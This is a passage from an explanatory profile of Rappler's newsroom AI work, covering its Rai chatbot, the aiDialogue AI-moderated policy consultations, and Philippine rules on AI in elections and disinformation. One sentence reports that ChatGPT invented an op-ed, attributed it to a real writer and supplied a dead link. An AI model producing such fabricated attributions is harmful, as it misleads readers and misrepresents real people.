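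Mistakes can still occur at every step. The graph may lack a link, the search may pick the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. GIJN lists Rai among newsroom chatbots whose makers call them experimental and capable of error. Because Rai depends on what Rappler has already published or vetted, it can offer little about a new fake in the first hours, before a reporter has looked into it.

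No public test of Rai's accuracy has turned up. Hapal said only that Rai's acceptance "seems to be OK". VERA Files has released slightly more about SEEK, its own chatbot for searching fact-checks. According to JournalismAI's *Vera Files*, 77 people took part in a trial in September 2025 and submitted 39 evaluations, giving the answers high marks for quality. But users who don't already know the answer to their question will have trouble spotting a wrong one.

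### A small public

DW Akademie's interviewer objected that Hapal's alternative would be "a rather small public sphere". Hapal replied that he hoped to bring in other newsrooms using the same technology, so that their communities could talk to one another.

On 28 September 2025, the Philippine Press Institute, an association with 65 members, and the regional newspapers SunStar Cebu and Daily Guardian each opened a public chat room on the platform. In SunStar's *Philippine news groups launch public chat rooms to strengthen local journalism*, the partners call this a first step towards an alternative to the big platforms. It was more modest than Ressa's 2024 plan to connect four other news sites, in different parts of the world, by the end of that year.

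By 2026 Rappler had renamed the chat space Muni, and it was still in use. In October the menu above Rappler's news stories, including Ranada's *Agnés Callamard returns to Manila for Rappler's Social Good Summit* (2026), linked to it. Rappler has no user numbers on record. Over roughly a day in mid-June 2026, its web view of the Press Institute's room showed about 50 posts in a row from automated accounts belonging to seven local news outlets. The accounts had posted links to the outlets' own articles, and no reader's message appeared among them. The room worked as a news feed that day, without the conversation Hapal had in mind, though this was one room around a public holiday and others may be livelier.

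The room was also less decentralised than the technology allows, and the newsrooms now relied on Rappler, though they had gained some independence from Facebook. A Matrix account's address includes the name of its server, and all seven outlets' accounts shared a server with Rappler's own rooms. When the partners launched their rooms, Rappler's was the only mobile app that could open them.

Hapal's figures may explain why a separate space struggles to attract people. He writes in *Why readers leave* that only about 15% of visits to Rappler's site involve more than one page, and that most of the audience will only ever see the article page. Someone who reads one story and leaves is unlikely to register for a chat room. His team surveyed 336 visitors to the site and 100 registered users and subscribers. About two-thirds said they often or almost always needed more context for complex stories,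 and over half left to look for it elsewhere when they did not get it.

His latest project, the Intelligent Reader Assistant, will explain unfamiliar names and events beside the article text, so that readers do not have to open a chatbot and think of a question. It will draw on the same graph and an archive of more than 400,000 articles. When Hapal described it, the team had finished the designs and planned to release the features in stages, starting with summaries. He called the ideas behind it "still theories" and said they could prove wrong.

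## Public consultation, media literacy and law

Three months before Rappler released its chat app, Hapal and four colleagues began using AI to ask Filipinos what rules AI should follow. Their tool, aiDialogue, is an online discussion room in which a chatbot questions participants and drafts policy ideas from their answers. OpenAI lists the team as Gemma Mendoza, Gilian Uy, Hapal, Ogoy San Juan and Maria Ressa, but does not specify Hapal's individual contribution.

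OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for the aiDialogue experiment. In May 2023 it invited proposals for democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded, and ten teams received $100,000 each, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Ressa announced aiDialogue on 16 September 2023 at Rappler's Social Good Summit in Metro Manila and said she wanted Filipino voices heard in policy on large language models (Rappler, 2023).

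### How aiDialogue works

Rappler instructed ChatGPT to play a focus group moderator called Rai, a name it later reused for its news chatbot. A session ran roughly as follows:

1. A small group of people with similar backgrounds entered a private chat room for about an hour and a half to discuss how AI should be governed.
2. The AI moderator collected their typed answers and summarised them.
3. It asked follow-up questions. If a teacher wrote that AI companies should answer for their mistakes, for instance, the moderator might ask who should pay for the damage.
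4. It turned the discussion into draft policy ideas, such as a rule on liability.

These drafts were a first stage. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day*, an attendee's notes on the ten teams' presentations, includes a step for refining Rappler's policies and a survey alongside the group discussions. The notes also mention the challenge of measuring how far the ideas agreed or contradicted each other. OpenAI named Hapal among the speakers that day, but its published transcript omits Rappler's talk.

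The team kept the groups small so it could trace each idea back to what participants had written. It also held spoken discussions, some in person, with human moderators, partly to include people less comfortable with technology. Comparing the formats would show whether people express their views differently in writing, for example by typing something they would not say to someone's face.

### What the 2023 consultations produced

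By 19 October 2023 the team had held 15 consultations, four of which combined human and AI moderators. The consultations generated 95 initial policy ideas, about six per session. Rappler took this as evidence that language models can process the views of many different people. The number alone is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce any number of ideas on request. It would be more useful to know how many of the 95 were distinct and whether participants recognised their own views in them.

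The consultations continued into November, with participants from across the country and various sectors. Rappler's articles report that transparency was one of the participants' main concerns, but do not list their ideas or give the number of participants. The demo-day notes mention one other subject, human oversight and liability.

Participants recognized that an AI moderator could handle more groups. But more of them found the human-led discussions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and said those sessions made them feel heard. Rappler described this as initial feedback and published no figures.

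People trusted the human-led sessions more, but the record of them was less reliable. The team transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, which made errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. According to Rappler, some of the errors significantly changed what a participant had meant. Typed sessions avoid this problem, but they suit people who are used to typing and have a good connection.

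Rappler also admitted that the models were poor at writing enforceable policy, so human experts had to add detail, and that organised networks could manipulate an online consultation as they had manipulated social media. Even an honest survey might only measure the effect of earlier propaganda. Small private groups are harder to flood with fake participants, but opening the tool to everyone, the main reason to use an AI moderator, would remove that protection.

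The participants were probably not typical Filipinos either. Rappler recruited them through its summit, its roadshows and an online invitation to its readers, which would attract people who already followed Rappler or were interested in AI. Some of the other teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

In January 2024 OpenAI said it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. Hapal later said that nothing concrete had come of Rappler's conversations with the company, but he was answering a question about partnerships with technology firms, not about the 95 ideas. There is no public evidence that any of these ideas changed an OpenAI product.

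Hapal told DW Akademie that local governments had also used the tool to consult their constituents and had then drawn up local policies. He added that Rappler had made money from AI-powered market research. He did not name the governments, policies or clients, or say whether the governments paid. If they did, Rappler was earning money from officials it reports on.

When the interviewer suggested that representative surveys were more reliable, Hapal replied that surveys also have limits and that aiDialogue adds qualitative information. That is a reasonable defence of a focus group, which can show why people object to a new road but not how many of them do. A mayor who cited an aiDialogue session as proof of public support would be misusing it.

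### Hapal's principles for newsroom AI

When asked what matters most in governing AI, Hapal cited a principle for his own newsroom: "We must be open about what data is used and what for." He also said Rappler was the first to publish an AI guideline, but did not specify whether he meant in the Philippines or worldwide. According to the East-West Center (2024), he told the Manila media conference in June 2024 that Rappler tells readers when content is AI-powered and that "nothing comes out without being reviewed by humans".

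Rappler's practice supports the claim about disclosure, since the AI-generated summaries above its articles carry a notice that they may contain errors. The claim about human review is harder to accept as stated, because Rappler's news chatbot and the AI moderator in aiDialogue reply immediately, leaving no time for an editor to check each message. Human review is possible for articles, but users of the live tools have to rely on disclosure and on limits the developers set beforehand.

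There are good reasons to want a human check. Rappler has described how ChatGPT invented an op-ed, attributed it to a real writer, and supplied a dead link.

The East-West Center also reported Hapal as saying that Rappler used ChatGPT to create profiles of 50,000 candidates during the 2022 election, but Filipinos voted on 9 May 2022 and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November. The report paraphrased Hapal, so the mistake may be the reporter's.

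The 50,000 profiles are plausible, since Rappler's 2022 knowledge graph needed about that many. No account by Rappler of the software used to produce them has been found. It may have been an earlier language model. Ressa once described an in-house team's review of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and said the model improved writing but "can't tell fact from fiction". She did not connect it with the profiles. Checking all the profiles would have taken one person more than 1,600 hours at two minutes each.

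### Teaching people to recognise disinformation

Hapal's recorded work on media literacy consists mainly of his 2024 talk to student journalists and the 2026 workshop he led with Mendoza. Rappler has reached a wider public through MovePH, its civic engagement arm, which runs roadshows with #FactsFirstPH, a coalition against disinformation. At the 2023 stop in Iloilo City, where Rappler also tested aiDialogue, one speaker argued that the coalition should focus on teaching communities to judge information because the law would always lag behind technology. According to Rappler, Mendoza told the same audience that journalists need the support of local communities.

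MovePH returned to Iloilo on 19 and 20 November 2024 to hold workshops and a public forum on generative AI and election misinformation, according to Daily Guardian's *Rappler to Hold Iloilo Forum on AI, Disinformation in Elections*. Before the 2025 vote, Rappler also trained journalists, civic advocates and data professionals to check claims with AI tools, according to Blog Watch's *Using AI for election reporting and monitoring* (2025).

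The evidence that such events work is thin. Daily Guardian's *Rappler Prepares Iloilo Youth Leaders for 2025 Polls* quotes participants who spoke warmly about media literacy and the power of their voices, but their enthusiasm does not show that anyone became better at recognising fakes. Rappler could test this by showing participants a mixture of real and fake clips before the training and again some weeks later. The test should include real clips because people who learn only to be suspicious may start rejecting genuine footage.

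### Comelec's AI rules for the 2025 election

The Commission on Elections (Comelec) first considered a stricter rule than disclosure when its chairman, George Garcia, proposed banning AI from the 2025 campaign. In June 2024 the Legal Network for Truthful Elections, a lawyers' group, argued for transparency instead, because its research on other countries had found that rules on content led to "censorship and abuse". Oliver Xavier Reyes, a law lecturer at the University of the Philippines, wanted Comelec to regulate the platforms, since the speech at issue is not theirs. *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* (Galaura, 2024) reported both arguments. *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign* reported that Garcia later told a Senate hearing AI could be helpful if people used it properly.

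Comelec adopted Resolution 11064 on 17 September 2024. The text, Comelec's *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), set detailed duties for candidates and parties that used AI in campaign material:

- They had to explain what AI had changed and confirm that everyone depicted had consented.
- On a poster, the notice had to be at least as large as the largest lettering.
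- In a video, it had to appear in writing and a voice had to read it out at the beginning and the end.
- The file also had to carry a watermark or other technical record of its origin.

Honest campaigns could easily follow these rules, but people who make deceptive deepfakes have no reason to label them. Comelec therefore also prohibited anyone from using deepfakes, cheapfakes, fake accounts or coordinated inauthentic behaviour to spread false information for or against a candidate or about the election. The resolution treats cheapfakes, which are misleading edits made without AI, as seriously as deepfakes, unlike most discussion of AI in elections.

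Its scope was broader than its legal basis clearly supported. Comelec relied on a section of the election code that punishes false reports about the printing of ballots, the postponement of a vote, the transfer of a polling place or the general conduct of an election. That wording would clearly cover a fake announcement that voting had moved to another day, but it is much harder to apply to a fake celebrity endorsement.

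Comelec also narrowed the rules before the campaign began. The original resolution required private individuals to register accounts they used mainly to campaign for or against a candidate, but a November 2024 amendment exempted them, according to The Manila Times' *Comelec amends guidelines on use of social media* (2024). The exemption spared ordinary supporters some paperwork but left Comelec without a list of the fan pages where so much of the AI content appeared.

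The rules were also temporary. The election period ended on 11 June 2025, just before the video of the AI-generated schoolboys spread. The rules might not have covered the video anyway, because it was about an impeachment.

### How Comelec enforced them

A Comelec task force monitored social media with a commercial search tool, working with the government's technology department and its cybercrime centre. When it found a violation, it could file a complaint, order the person responsible to explain, and ask the platform to remove the post. Comelec could not compel a platform to comply, and if one refused, the task force had to refer the matter to other agencies.

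In February 2025 Comelec published a list of approved campaign accounts. It told Senate candidates and party-list groups that had not complied to take down their accounts, or it would ask the platforms to remove them, according to *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners*.

The task force's first cybercrime complaint of the election concerned Jeryll Harold Respicio, a candidate for vice mayor in Isabela province. It did not involve deepfakes. GMA News' *Comelec files cybercrime complaint vs Isabela vice mayoral bet* reports that he had claimed on social media that he could manipulate the results. This false claim stayed online for more than two weeks. He posted the videos on 24 and 25 January and they came down on 10 February, according to *Isabela vice mayoral bet faces rap over poll manipulation videos*.

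Arizona State University's *Country Profile* (2026), a case study by the intergovernmental body International IDEA, is much more positive. It credits the monitoring with "significantly reducing the spread of harmful narratives" and reports that election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh have looked to the Philippine rules as a model. However, it gives no figures for the reduction and relies mainly on interviews with Comelec's own experts. No case has been found of Comelec penalising a candidate for undisclosed AI, although fact-checkers identified likely deepfakes during the campaign. Some of those were scams, so the lack of penalties does not prove that Comelec ignored offenders.

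Hapal has no recorded position on the resolution. His disclosure rule has a similar aim, but he presents it as something newsrooms should do and has not said whether the state should require it of politicians.

### The Digital Media Anti-False Information Act

On 3 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a much broader measure by 286 votes to 3, with seven abstentions. Its principal author is Sandro Marcos, the House majority leader and the president's eldest son, according to Nhamo (2026) in *The Philippines Wants to Criminalize Disinformation and Zimbabwe Should Pay Attention*. The bill targets troll farms, bot networks, groups that run fake accounts, and foreign-backed influence operations. It also covers AI-made or AI-altered images, video and sound released without disclosure in order to mislead the public, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake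 accounts* (2026).

Supporters of a criminal law present it as a defence against disinformation and foreign interference. Twinmark's quick return after Facebook banned it gives them a reasonable argument, because a criminal law could reach the people who finance and direct such a business, wherever they post.

To convict someone of spreading false information, prosecutors would have to prove that the accused knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and intended to cause "verifiable public harm" or a serious threat to national security. An honest mistake would not meet this test, nor would a supporter's sincere belief that Duterte was on his way home. The penalty would be six to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to ₱2 million.

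Twinmark's owners might escape it as well, since a publisher seeking advertising income does not necessarily intend public harm. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on the provisions against coordinated fake accounts instead.

Critics doubt that the intent requirement would protect people in practice. In CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can’t mean giving the government a mandate* (2026), Josalee Deinla, secretary-general of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, points out that most of the bill's safeguards work only as defences once an investigation has begun. A journalist who is eventually acquitted would still have faced arrest, legal costs and months of disrupted work. Many journalists would avoid that risk by not publishing.

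Deinla supports regulating the advertising and recommendation systems that make disinformation profitable, which the bill also attempts. But she objects that it puts the heaviest burden on individuals, who could go to prison, while platforms would face only administrative penalties and written warnings. Government agencies would have to correct their own misleading statements but would face no penalty for failing to do so. She also considers the definitions too broad, including a clause on people who coordinate with a foreign-funded covert influence operation. Rappler's OpenAI grant was openly announced and should fall outside that clause, but only if prosecutors adhere to the word "covert".

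It also matters who would apply the law. Nhamo notes that Tsek.ph and VERA Files each found Marcos to be the biggest beneficiary of disinformation in the 2022 election. This is a good reason to keep decisions about truth away from officials with an interest in the answer, though it does not make his son's bill wrong. The House bill is one of several. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) describes proposals that would let authorities order the removal of posts, and some that appear to reserve the maximum penalties for journalists. One Senate bill would give this takedown power to the justice department's cybercrime office.

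Journalists and researchers strongly oppose the House bill, according to *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026). Sandro Marcos had asked Congress to prioritise a bill on disinformation as long as it was "balanced". Some media advocates would prefer a general law on responsible AI, covering transparency, privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*.

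The bill was awaiting Senate approval in September 2026, the latest confirmed status as of December. Hapal has no recorded position on it.
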